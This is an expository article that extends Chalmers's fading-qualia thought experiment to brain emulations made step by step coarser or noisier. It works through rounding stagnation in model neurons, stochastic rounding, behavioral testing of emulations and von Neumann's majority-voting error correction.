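# Fading-qualia reasoning for emulated minds made coarser or noisier step by step

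## The gradual-replacement argument and the question it raises for emulations

The fading-qualia argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind meant to show that a person's experience would stay exactly the same if their brain cells were replaced, a few at a time, with electronic parts that do the same jobs. Qualia are the properties of experience, such as what it is like to see red or to have a headache. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known form in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), and he credits Pylyshyn, Savitt, Cuda and Searle with earlier versions of the replacement scenario.

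In Chalmers's series, the material of the brain changes while its workings stay the same. Another series could change the workings instead. It would start with a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain, and each step would make the model slightly cruder or more random, until it no longer works as a mind at all. Chalmers did not design his argument for this series, but most of the concepts needed to think about it come from him.

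### Functional organization and grain

Chalmers starts from the premise, which he takes to be widely accepted, that experience depends in some lawful way on physical properties. People disagree about which properties matter. Some have proposed the brain's biochemistry, others quantum effects. Chalmers proposes functional organization, the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. A specification of functional organization contains only a list of components, the possible states of each, and two kinds of rules. The first kind determines each component's next state from the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and the second determines how the outputs depend on the components.

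*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) describes a system with two components, x and y, and an input u, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every tick, x takes the value y just had, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input was 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is x. These rules are the system's whole organization, and two silicon switches could realize it, as could any other pair of stable two-state parts whose changes follow the rules. Chalmers thinks a silicon system could in principle realize the organization of a brain's neurons in the same way, though with vastly more components.

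Any physical system has many functional organizations, because there are many ways to divide it into parts. The grain of a description is how finely it divides the system into parts and states. Chalmers points out that one could probably describe the brain as two components, one per hemisphere. That description would omit nearly everything that makes people behave differently from one another, so "same functional organization" means little until we specify the grain.

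Chalmers defines the relevant grain of organization as one fine enough to determine the system's behavioral capacities and dispositions. A disposition here is what the system would do for each possible input, not just what it happens to do on one run. Two people might give identical answers all afternoon and still differ in their dispositions, if they would have answered some unasked question differently. For the brain, Chalmers thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough, and he allows that a coarser level might do. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that replacement parts bigger than a neuron might also preserve fine-grained organization in Chalmers's sense, provided that they leave behavioral capacities unchanged. Several levels of description may therefore meet Chalmers's condition, and this leeway becomes important once the parts of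 an emulation start to merge.

Two systems with the same dispositions can still differ in organization, because having the same organization also requires their internal components to correspond. Kanai and Ma show why one might insist on this. A table that lists the output the small x-and-y system would give for every possible history of inputs has the same dispositions as the system. But if an experimenter sets y to 1 by hand, the change affects the system's later states according to its rule, while nothing in the table corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma conclude that a functional account of consciousness has to include how the internal parts respond to interference as well as the system's outputs.

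Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs when they share their functional organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states at the time. He adds the second condition to exclude cases like a sleeping twin, who might share a waking person's organization but not that person's experiences. He defends the principle of organizational invariance, under which any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to those of the original.

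### The silicon duplicate and the half-replaced Joe

Many philosophers reject the principle. Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to carry out the functions of a brain, and thought it bizarre that a group mind should result. John Searle made a similar point about water pipes. Philosophers call these cases of absent qualia, because the organization is present without the experience. Chalmers first responds that intuition is a poor guide here, since it is just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, and they do. That response only gets him a stand-off, which he tries to break with the gradual series.

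Chalmers starts by assuming the opposite of what he wants to show, that absent qualia are possible under the actual laws of nature. A conscious person could then have a functional isomorph with no experience at all. For concreteness, Chalmers supposes that the isomorph lacks experience because it is made of silicon chips, and he calls it Robot. Mogensen, retelling the argument, calls the conscious person Dave.

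A series of small steps connects Dave to Robot. In the first case after Dave, a chip replaces a single neuron. It receives the neuron's electrical and chemical inputs, computes the neuron's response, and converts the result into the right electrical and chemical outputs. In the second case, chips replace two neighboring neurons and exchange signals directly, so they no longer need conversion hardware between them. Later cases replace larger and larger blocks, leaving biochemistry only at the edges of the silicon region and finally nowhere. If cells other than neurons turn out to matter, the procedure replaces them too. Every system in the series is a functional isomorph of Dave with his behavioral dispositions, and the last is a copy of Robot.

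Chalmers imagines Dave at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by shouting fans and bright red and yellow uniforms. Dave experiences all this vividly, while Robot, by assumption, experiences nothing. Chalmers concludes that somewhere between Dave and Robot, rich experience either vanishes outright at a single step or fades over many.

Chalmers thinks the first option is unlikely, since it would require a sudden break in the laws of nature unlike any known elsewhere. To see what the remaining option, fading, would involve, he considers Joe, a system about halfway along whose experience has degraded a good deal but not disappeared. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe perhaps sees a tepid pink, and many shades that look different to Dave look alike to Joe. Joe hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as the mildest twinge.

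Yet Joe is Dave's functional isomorph, so he says everything that Dave would say. He exclaims over the bright uniforms and complains about the noise and his head. If somebody asks, he claims to see many subtly different reds. And if judging is a matter of how one's cognitive machinery works, he also judges all of this to be true. He is conscious, he reasons as well as Dave does, nothing in his functioning has gone wrong, and he is mistaken about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. In the cases we know, he argues, conscious beings who are rational and attentive can generally form accurate judgments about their experience. (How much trust introspection deserves is a dispute in its own right.)

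If sudden disappearance and fading are both implausible, so is the assumption that led to them, and Robot has experiences after all. Chalmers finds it far more reasonable that Joe's experience is just as rich as Dave's and that replacement changes nothing. In the lecture notes *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, Speaks (2018) reduces the argument to two premises: if absent qualia are empirically possible, then so are fading qualia, and fading qualia are not empirically possible.

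Searle had described the middle of the series differently, with a patient who notices his experience shrinking. The patient wants to cry out "I'm going totally blind", but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that no process in the system could correspond to amazement or a wish to scream, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done in Dave and the chips are doing the work of the neurons they replaced. Unless beliefs are wholly independent of the brain, Joe believes what Dave believes.

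Chalmers acknowledges several limits to the argument. He presents it as a plausibility argument, not a proof, and it addresses only what can happen under the actual laws of nature, not what is merely conceivable. It also applies only to functional isomorphs, so if silicon cannot do what neurons do, no silicon isomorph exists and the principle is unaffected. Strictly speaking, it shows only that Robot has some experience, since experience could change gradually from red to blue across the series without anyone being as badly mistaken as Joe. To argue that isomorphs have the same experience, Chalmers adds a second thought experiment, "dancing qualia", in which a switch moves control back and forth between part of a brain and its silicon duplicate. If the two gave different experiences, the colors the subject experiences would change with each switch without the subject noticing. Chalmers finds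 that even less credible than Joe's case.

Chalmers objects to the idea that experience could fade while functioning stays constant. He grants that experience fades in ordinary life, for instance as a person falls asleep, but the drowsy person's functioning declines too, and the drowsy person does not go on insisting that everything is vivid.

### From replaced brains to emulated ones

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) later applied the same reasoning to minds that run on computers. He supposes a perfect upload, in which a computational element duplicates the input-output behavior of each neuron and of anything else in the brain that matters. Such an upload is a functional isomorph of the brain. It could be made gradually, with tiny devices that each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it. Experience might vanish suddenly, fade out, or stay present throughout, and Chalmers again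 argues that it would stay. He also distinguishes two ways it could fade. A person might lose whole elements of experience, and still see but no longer hear, or might lose distinctions within it, and see in black and white instead of color.

A computer model of this kind is usually called an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish an emulation, which reproduces a system's internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description, from a simulation, which reproduces its outward results. In their notation, the brain has state x(t) at time t, next state f(I, x(t)) given input I, and output g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t), transition rule F and output rule G. The model simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is also an emulation if F is the same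 rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabeling of states. Its outputs then resemble the brain's because its inner workings do, rather than because of a clever choice of G.

No real emulation of a brain would meet this standard exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until brain and model diverge. They suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. People can think despite that noise, and a model that met this standard would be practically indistinguishable from one way the original brain might have behaved. Kanai and Ma also accept that exact equivalence is too strict a requirement for realistic systems, and treat approximate realization as a separate question.

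Accepting some error in an emulation raises the question of what happens as the error grows. Two simple ways to increase it are coarse-graining and noise injection. Coarse-graining replaces detailed parts or states of the emulation with fewer, simpler ones, such as a single unit in place of a cluster of simulated neurons. Noise injection adds some randomness to how the parts respond to their inputs. Repeating either in small steps produces a degradation series, an ordered set of emulations, each slightly coarser or noisier than the one before. Early in the series, the emulation talks and acts as the person would. The behavioral break is the later stretch where what the emulation is disposed to say and do first changes noticeably, and by the end of the series no working mind is left.

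Unlike the series from Dave to Robot, this one changes the system's organization. Chalmers could hold that experience survives to the last step of his series because the organization stayed constant, but hardly anyone would say that the scrambled program at the end of this one has experience. If the emulation at the start has experience, then it must disappear somewhere along the way. The early part of the series resembles Joe's situation, in that behavior has not changed, and the late part resembles falling asleep. How much of Chalmers's argument applies to systems that are no longer strict isomorphs is disputed.

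The question presupposes that a good emulation has experience. Someone who thinks that experience requires living tissue will deny this and conclude that the emulations in the series have no experience to lose. But the presupposition is common, at least among people who work on the subject. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, a group that probably leaned toward those who take the idea seriously. The median respondent put the probability that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle at 90%, and the respondents judged brain simulations the most likely kind of system to qualify. Gradual replacement was among the reasons offered.

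### The possible answers

Take an emulation of Dave at the basketball game, headache included, and start degrading it. These are the main accounts of what happens to its experience:

- Experience stays as it was until behavior changes. The headache throbs as before right up to the behavioral break, and whatever decline follows goes along with a decline in functioning.
- Experience fades smoothly in character. Bright red turns to tepid pink and the throb to a twinge, perhaps while the emulation still reports the originals. This is Joe's condition, moved to a computer.
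- Experience fades smoothly in extent. Parts of it drop out, hearing first, say, and then the edges of vision, while the parts that remain are as vivid as ever.
- Experience fades smoothly in amount. The headache feels no different and nothing is missing from the scene, but there is less of the whole experience, in the sense in which there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have it. Mogensen attributes an answer of this kind, for the original replacement series, to a 2006 paper by Nick Bostrom. It allows for fractional experience, such as 0.85 of one stream.
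- Experience vanishes abruptly. One emulation has all of Dave's experience and the next, which differs from it by a single small simplification, has none.
- Experience becomes indeterminate. Over some stretch of the series it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the emulation has any experience.

Mogensen develops the last of these answers for Chalmers's own series. On this view, as the chips accumulate, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but it remains definite that he has no other, paler one. Mogensen distinguishes this from Bostrom's proposal, because 0.85 of an experience is a definite quantity, whereas in an indeterminate case there is no definite fact about whether the experience is there.

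Some of the answers can combine. An emulation's experience might lose character and extent together, or it might stay the same until the behavioral break and become indeterminate only afterward.

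## Setting up a series of coarser or noisier emulations

Building a degradation series for Dave requires choosing how detailed the first emulation is, what to simplify or randomize, and which parts to start with. These choices matter because two series that start from the same emulation can pass through very different minds, whereas the order of replacing neurons with chips hardly matters in Chalmers's series.

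Nobody has yet emulated a person, or even a fly, as Mineault pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) after a wave of viral demonstrations. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the best models reproduce specific behaviors of the worm *C. elegans* and known circuit dynamics in the fruit fly, while simulations near the scale of a human brain use much simplified neurons.

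### Levels of description

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which one might model a brain, from the finest (11) to the coarsest (1).

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |
| 10 | The positions and random behavior of single molecules |
| 9 | Where protein complexes sit within each cell |
| 8 | How proteins assemble into complexes |
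| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages across the cell membrane |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses |
| 3 | Activity of neurons or groups of neurons, averaged over time |
| 2 | Brain regions, each treated as one module, and their connections |
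| 1 | High-level representations of information, as in classic AI |

From level 4 upward, each level includes everything in the next coarser level and adds more detail. Moving from level 6 to level 5, for example, removes only the chemical concentrations.

The starting emulation has to be fine enough to have Dave's mind. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, participants roughly agreed that this would take between level 4 and level 6. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought that at least the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. These were guesses, and there has been little progress since. Zanichelli and colleagues still list as unresolved the question of which biological details an emulation needs.

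The harm done by making an emulation coarser depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that large-scale behavior can be predicted without tracking small-scale details. In a laser, one can predict how the light grows and decays without following individual atoms. This is impossible in a turbulent fluid, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. If the chemistry of a synapse resembles the laser, an emulation could replace it with a simple rule about signal strength without changing anything at larger scales. Simplification might then do no harm over many steps of the series, then suddenly do a lot. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at least one such separation exists between atoms and the whole brain. They also cite evidence that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decisions, so the separation may be incomplete.

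The eleven levels are too far apart to be the steps of the series. Going from level 4 to level 3 discards the timing of every spike in the brain at once, and an abrupt change in experience at a step that size would be unsurprising. Chalmers's case against sudden disappearance relies on small steps. A usable series could convert one neuron or one cluster at a time, or make small changes to quantities within a level.

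### Compartments, time steps and bits

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, examine the choices involved in building an emulation on a limited budget. Most of the ways they discuss to save money are also ways to degrade an emulation.

One way to make an emulation coarser is to use fewer compartments per neuron. A detailed model of a neuron divides the cell and its branches into thousands of small compartments, each with its own voltage. Modelers can merge compartments while keeping the cell's responses much the same, and the error grows gradually as they merge more. There is no established rule for how many compartments are enough.

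Another way to make an emulation coarser is to use a longer time step. A computer advances a simulated brain one step at a time, and halving the step typically doubles the computation. If the steps are too long, the simulated neurons start to fire in a synchrony that the real brain does not have. This synchrony fades as the steps get shorter.

An emulation can also store each variable in fewer bits. A variable with b bits can take 2^b values. Ordinary computers use 64 bits by default, but some neural models work with only 8, and a few with only one.

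An emulation can also lack some of the brain's connections. Linssen and Koene mention that a reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain seems to have left out some synapses. If synapses store memories, such omissions could cause amnesia, so a series that deletes synapses might remove some of Dave's memories while he still talks fluently about the game in front of him.

Linssen and Koene stress that these choices interact, and that nobody knows in advance whether adding bits helps as much as doubling the compartments. So coarseness has no single scale. An emulation can be degraded along many dimensions, and each series takes only one path through them, so the fortieth emulation in one series need not be as degraded as the fortieth in another.

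The designer also has to decide whether to retune the emulation after each step. Retuning can keep behavior steady while the underlying organization disappears. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walks very much like a fly, but they call it biologically meaningless. With enough retuning, a series could keep Dave's side of the conversation going after most of his organization had gone, but the later versions would be simulations of Dave rather than emulations. A series meant to test what happens to experience should probably not retune the remaining parts.

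### A neuron that never fires

A small calculation shows how coarse-graining can break a part. In a simple model neuron, the voltage v drifts toward a target value E, which depends on the input the neuron is receiving. At each time step, the computer applies the rule

v ← v + (Δt/τ)(E − v)

where Δt is the length of the time step and τ sets how quickly the neuron responds. Take Δt = 0.1 milliseconds and τ = 20 milliseconds. The neuron rests at −65 millivolts (mV) and fires if its voltage reaches −50 mV. A steady input now sets E to −45 mV. The gap between v and E is 20 mV, so the first update is (0.1/20) × 20 = 0.1 mV. Later updates get smaller as the gap closes, and with exact arithmetic the neuron fires after about 28 milliseconds.

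If the computer now stores the voltage in 8 bits over a range of 100 mV, it has 256 possible values, about 0.39 mV apart. When it adds 0.1 mV to −65 mV, it rounds the result back to −65 mV, because 0.1 is less than half of 0.39. The same happens at every later step, so the voltage never changes and the neuron never fires, however long the input lasts.

Numerical analysts call this stagnation. *Reduced-Precision Stochastic Simulation for Mathematical Biology* (2026) describes a case where a simulation's clock stops advancing because each time step is too small, relative to the time already elapsed, to change the stored total.

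This neuron fails abruptly as the number of bits falls. With 11 bits, it fires after about 25 milliseconds, a little early. With 10 bits, its voltage stalls near −55 mV and it never fires. A shorter time step ought to make the model more accurate, but it makes this problem worse because it shrinks every update. A longer time step can fix it. With Δt = 1 millisecond, the 8-bit neuron fires after 27 milliseconds, which is almost right. Coarsening both the time step and the precision therefore does less damage here than coarsening the precision alone.

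The example also complicates Sandberg and Bostrom's use of the brain's own noise as the standard of precision. They mention background noise of tens of microvolts in electrical recordings. With 13 bits, neighboring voltages in the model are about 12 microvolts apart, which is within that noise. Yet the model's voltage stops about 1.2 mV short of its target, a hundred times the spacing, because the rounding errors all go in the same direction. A neuron whose target lay 1 mV above its firing threshold would not fire.

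### Noise that repairs a coarse model

Rounding at random fixes this and takes little extra computation. The exact result of the first update lies about a quarter of the way from one storable value to the next (0.1/0.39 ≈ 0.26). If the computer rounds up with probability 0.26 and down with probability 0.74, the voltage stays where it is most of the time and jumps by 0.39 mV about one time in four. The average change is 0.26 × 0.39 ≈ 0.1 mV, the same as the change before rounding.

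*What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. The probability of rounding up equals the fraction of the gap between the two nearest representable values that the exact value has covered, so the rounded values average to the exact value. In the model neuron, each update is proportional to the voltage's remaining distance from the level it is approaching, so the voltage averaged over many runs follows the exact curve all the way up. On a single run, the randomly rounded voltage has typically strayed from the curve by about a millivolt by the time the exact neuron would fire, so the neuron fires early on some runs and late on others.

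Random rounding is a form of noise injection. It is equivalent to adding a random amount to each new voltage, equally likely to be anywhere between −0.195 and +0.195 mV, and then rounding to the nearest value as before. If the noise is smaller than about 0.095 mV in either direction, it never pushes the voltage past the halfway point, and the neuron stays stuck. At 0.195 mV, the rounded voltage is right on average. Much larger noise obscures the signal. The effects of coarse rounding and noise therefore don't simply add up. If someone gradually increases the noise in the 8-bit neuron, at first nothing changes, then the neuron starts working, and eventually it gets worse again.

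Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations*, found much the same in a more realistic model neuron. They gave it a constant input and compared the timing of its 650th spike with the timing in 64-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers and ordinary rounding, a regular-spiking neuron never fired, because one of its updates kept rounding to zero. With random rounding it did fire, but the 650th spike came between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds late in a run of over a minute. A fast-spiking neuron fired with either kind of rounding, and random rounding improved its timing substantially with one numerical method but barely with another.

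Hopkins and colleagues also tried adding noise to the neuron's input without changing the rounding. At higher precision, even the smallest amount often improved the timing. In some cases it made the timing worse at first, and beyond a certain level the timing always drifted. In a different 16-bit model, *FeNN* (2025) reports that replacing rounding toward zero with random rounding cut the error in the simulated voltage from 0.13 to 0.045. These results are all for single neurons. Whether noise would help a whole coarse emulation is unknown, but the mechanism is general enough to make this a serious possibility.

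Learning is especially vulnerable to stagnation because each change to a synapse is small compared with the synapse's strength. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) uses random rounding to keep such changes from always being rounded away. Without random rounding, a coarse emulation of Dave might hold a normal conversation but remember nothing of it afterward.

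### Noise that the brain may need

If noise can help a coarse emulation, it might also help a brain. Corry Shores argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that randomness may be part of how brains work, in which case an emulation without it would be incomplete. Neurons respond differently to the same stimulus each time, and Shores cites work by Alex Pouget's team suggesting that this variation helps the brain estimate how uncertain it should be. Shores also cites a 1991 experiment by A. F. Murray, who trained an artificial neural network to recognize vowels. Limiting the number of bits made the network learn worse, whereas noise of about 20% on its connections and activity made it learn better. Murray's explanation, which fits the rounding example, is that rounding rules out small changes to a connection, while noise makes the connection's value vary without changing its average.

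Shores concludes that an emulation would need analog hardware, but the evidence does not show this. A 2011 commentary on the paper replies that with enough bits the rounding errors would be no worse than analog noise, and that random-number generators can supply whatever randomness a brain requires. Sandberg and Bostrom had already proposed building noise into emulations, partly because noise can help sense organs pick up faint signals. Murray's result, which is about learning in one artificial network, gives some reason to think that noise is useful in brains, but no reason to think that a computer could not provide it.

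So a faithful emulation of Dave will probably be noisy from the start, and it may work best with some noise. Removing noise could also degrade it, and the first steps of a noise-injection series may even improve it slightly.

### Two ways to make a part unreliable

Suppose a simulated neuron normally fires whenever its input passes a threshold, and the designer wants it to fail to fire one time in ten. The designer could leave the neuron's rule alone and add a random-number generator that disables the neuron on a tenth of all time steps. Or the designer could change the rule itself, so that the neuron fires with probability 0.9 when its input passes the threshold. Nobody could tell from a record of the neuron's inputs and outputs which method the designer had used.

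Their inner workings differ, however. When the chance device doesn't interfere, the neuron fitted with it is the original, working neuron and would have responded correctly to any input. The neuron with the probabilistic rule is always unreliable, because even when it responds correctly, it could have responded wrongly to the same input. Nick Bostrom's argument for fractional experience draws on both kinds of unreliability.

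The effect of a chance device depends on how much of the emulation it controls. A single device that pauses the whole emulation on 15% of time steps leaves it working perfectly on the other 85%. If each of 1,000 neurons instead has its own device, which disables it on one step in a thousand, all of them work at once on only 37% of steps (0.999^1000). With the billions of neurons in a human brain, all of them would practically never work at once. A neuron that fails to fire also changes what other neurons receive next, so even when no device is disabling a neuron, the emulation could be in a state that Dave's brain would not have reached.

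In software the distinction is small. Programs normally get their randomness from a generator that follows fixed rules, and Sandberg and Bostrom think this would be good enough for an emulation if the sequence took long enough to repeat. The "probabilistic" neuron is then a fixed rule plus a generator, just like the neuron with the chance device. They still differ in how the program uses the random number. With the chance device, the program has an intact rule for the correct response and the random number blocks it, whereas with the probabilistic rule, the program uses the random number to work out the response. Anyone who thinks this difference matters for experience must hold that experience depends on organization at a finer grain than the single neuron.

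### Order and end points

Suppose a designer is replacing each cluster of simulated neurons with a single unit and is halfway through. If the designer chose clusters at random, about half the clusters in every brain region have been replaced. If the designer went region by region, starting with hearing, the auditory regions are fully coarsened and the visual regions are unchanged. The designer could instead have degraded all parts of the emulation together, for instance by removing one bit at a time from every variable, in which case every part is now somewhat degraded.

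These halfway emulations suggest different conclusions. With the auditory regions ruined, experience seems to shrink in extent, though the emulation would also stop responding to the shouting fans, so its behavior would change early. Degrading everything together suggests a general dulling instead, and a device that pauses the whole emulation suggests a smaller amount of an unchanged experience. A conclusion that holds for only one order may result more from that order than from the nature of experience.

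The order of replacement also affects how much noise the emulation gains. A unit that stands for a whole cluster outputs an average firing rate, but an ordinary simulated neuron next to it takes individual spikes as input. The emulation has to convert the rate into spikes, commonly by generating them at random. Replacing clusters in random order creates the most borders between coarse and fine parts, so it adds the most noise of this kind.

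These series also end in different ways. Coarsening the emulation to level 1 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale may not destroy the mind, since a good enough program at that level might still talk like Dave. To reach an emulation that clearly does not work, the designer has to keep merging units until very few are left. If the series removes bits, the emulation has fewer and fewer distinct states, and with no bits left its state cannot change. Work that El Arar and colleagues review found that ordinary rounding at low precision traps simulated chaotic systems in short repeating cycles, and that random rounding lets them escape. If the series lengthens the time step, the model neuron described above overshoots its target once Δt exceeds τ, and beyond 2τ its voltage swings more widely with every time step.

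The two kinds of unreliable part also lead to different end points. When chance devices disable every neuron all the time, the emulation is silent, but its program still contains every rule of Dave's organization, and those rules would run if the devices allowed it. If the neurons' own rules become entirely random instead, the neurons may fire as often as before, but what each one does no longer depends on any of the others.

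## Finding the point where behavior changes

Where behavior changes in Dave's series depends on what counts as the same behavior. A degraded emulation might produce the same outputs as Dave on one run, have the same dispositions over all possible inputs, make the same judgments about its own experience, or keep the same internal organization at a stated level of detail. These criteria are ordered from least to most demanding, and a series can stop meeting the demanding ones long before the others.

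### What an emulation can preserve

Matching outputs on one run is very little evidence that an emulation still works, because the match could be luck. Suppose Dave answers twenty yes-or-no questions about the game and his headache. A program that answers at random will match all twenty answers about once in a million runs. Even on that run, it would have had only an even chance of matching his answer to a twenty-first question. Lucky runs do still raise a question about partial experience.

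Requiring the same dispositions rules out the random program. In a noisy emulation, a disposition has to be a set of probabilities, since the emulation may answer the same question differently on different runs. Dave's dispositions are probabilistic too. If he could hear "How's your head?" twice in exactly the same state, noise in his neurons might lead him to say "awful" once and "pounding" the next time. An emulation has his dispositions if, for every sequence of inputs, it gives each possible response about as often as he would.

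A table of Dave's answers could match his dispositions without sharing his judgments, because it need not contain any thought that his head hurts. For Chalmers, beliefs depend on internal processes, so an emulation shares Dave's judgment about his headache if it has an internal state with the same causes and effects. For example, the state would arise from the pain signals, prompt a search for aspirin and leave a memory of a bad evening.

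Sameness of organization is the strictest condition, and whether it holds depends on how finely the organization is described. At the finest grain, the first step of a series already breaks it, because the step is meant to change the organization. At a coarser grain, it may still hold. If one unit replaces a cluster of neurons and follows the same rule as the whole cluster did, the old and new emulations still match at the level of clusters, though not of individual neurons. If the cluster-level description is fine enough to determine dispositions, the two are still functional isomorphs by Chalmers's definition.

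### Why an exact match is too strict

A tester might require the emulation to match the activity of Dave's brain moment by moment. No emulation could pass this test for long, because small errors grow chaotically, as Sandberg and Bostrom describe. Dave himself would fail it if he were run twice with slightly different noise.

A circuit much simpler than a brain shows how fast this can happen. *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (Mozeika, Saad and Raymond, 2010) studies layers of gates in which each gate takes three random signals from the layer before and outputs the majority value. It found that the circuit amplifies tiny differences in its input if it starts with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, even if every gate works perfectly. Changing one input changes a gate's output only when its other two inputs disagree, which happens half the time. With three inputs per gate, the share of differing signals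 therefore grows by a factor of about 3 × ½ = 1.5 per layer. Two copies that start out differing in one signal per million will differ in more than a quarter of their signals by the thirty-third layer, and eventually in half, which is no better than chance.

So a fair test compares statistics. The emulation's activity and answers should vary as Dave's would, but no single run has to match one of his.

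### Functional tests and what they miss

Linssen and Koene propose testing emulations at two levels. At the network level, a tester would compare how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes are distributed, how strongly neurons are correlated and how the network responds to stimuli. At the personal level, the tester would use standard psychological tests, such as responding when a letter in a sequence matches the one a fixed number of places back, or naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color. The tester would add questionnaires, tests of the person's professional skills and questions about private memories. The emulation should match the original person rather than score well, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also be dyslexic.

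They also suggest running versions with different time steps or numbers of bits through the same tests, as a degradation series requires. An emulation is in one way a better test subject than a person, because a tester can save its state, ask a question, restore the state, and then ask a different question or repeat the first with new random noise. This gets much closer to measuring dispositions than an ordinary interview can.

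Still, no finite set of questions covers every possible input. If an emulation answers 1,000 questions as Dave would, its failure rate could plausibly be 0.3%, since an emulation that fails that often has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. Even this figure applies only to questions like those on the test. An emulation that has lost a few old memories, or can't form new ones, may pass every test given in a single afternoon. Linssen and Koene point out that some processes in cells may affect behavior in ways that only a specific test would detect. They add that there is no agreed set of tests or clear passing score, and that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient.

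Small changes also take many answers to detect. Suppose Dave gets 5% of the items wrong on some test and a degraded emulation gets 6% wrong. A tester needs about 8,000 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A tester who collects more answers will therefore place the break earlier in the series.

### A thousand steps without protection

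Tests can locate the break in a particular series, but they don't explain why it falls there. A simple model helps explain it. Suppose an emulation performs a task as a chain of operations, each with an independent 0.99 probability of being right, and nothing corrects mistakes. The chance that all n operations are right is 0.99^n, which is about 37% for 100 operations and about 0.004% for 1,000.

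This exaggerates the damage a little, because a later mistake can undo an earlier one. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that came out in print in 1956, took this into account. He considered a memory that holds one bit and copies it at every step, with probability ε of flipping it. Let m be the margin of right over wrong, meaning the probability that the bit is right minus the probability that it is wrong. The margin starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by 1 − 2ε, so after s steps

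m = (1 − 2ε)^s

With ε = 0.01, half the margin is gone after 34 steps. After 1,000 steps, less than two billionths of the original margin is left. Von Neumann stressed that the main problem is that the output no longer has anything to do with what went into the memory, more than that it is incorrect.

Dave can follow a basketball game, which this reasoning would rule out because his synapses are far less than 99% reliable. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) takes a realistic failure rate for synapses to be about one in two. The usual explanation for how the brain works despite this, reviewed in *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues, 2026), is that it spreads each piece of information over many neurons, so the noise in single neurons averages out.

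### Majority voting

Von Neumann worked out how well a simple form of redundancy can correct errors. In his scheme, a bundle of many lines carries copies of the same yes-or-no signal. At each stage, a new set of gates reads the bundle. Each gate takes three random lines and outputs the majority value, except that with probability ε it errs and outputs the opposite. The outputs form the bundle for the next stage. These are the same gates that amplified small differences in the circuit described earlier. Here they can remove errors because the lines are all supposed to agree.

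Let η be the share of lines that are wrong. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two lines are wrong, which has probability 3η²(1 − η), or if all three are, which has probability η³. The total is 3η² − 2η³. If 10% of the lines are wrong, only 2.8% of the majorities are wrong.

The margin of right over wrong lines is m = 1 − 2η. Substituting η = (1 − m)/2 gives a margin of (3m − m³)/2 after a perfect vote. The gates' own errors then multiply the margin by 1 − 2ε, just as in the one-bit memory. So each stage applies the rule

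m ← (1 − 2ε)(3m − m³)/2

In a steady state, the margin is the same before and after a stage. This is always true at m = 0, where half the lines are wrong and the signal is lost. If m is not zero, dividing both sides by m gives 1 = (1 − 2ε)(3 − m²)/2, and therefore

m² = 3 − 2/(1 − 2ε)

| Gate error ε | Steady margin m | Share of lines that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 94% |
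| 0.10 | 0.71 | 85% |
| 0.15 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 0.16 | 0.24 | 62% |
| 1/6 or more | 0 | 50% |

With 1% error, the unprotected memory loses almost all of its signal in 1,000 steps, while a bundle with enough lines keeps a margin of 0.98 for any chosen length of time. From ε = 1/6 upward, the equation's only solution is m = 0, so voting can no longer preserve the signal.

Von Neumann gave the same formula for the steady share of wrong lines in different notation, η = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))). Mozeika and colleagues derived the same margin with methods from the physics of magnets. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, reaches the limit of 1/6 with a shorter derivation and includes a graph showing that voting can also increase errors. With ε = 0.1, voting helps only if more than about 15% of the lines are wrong. If fewer are, the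 gates add more errors than they remove.

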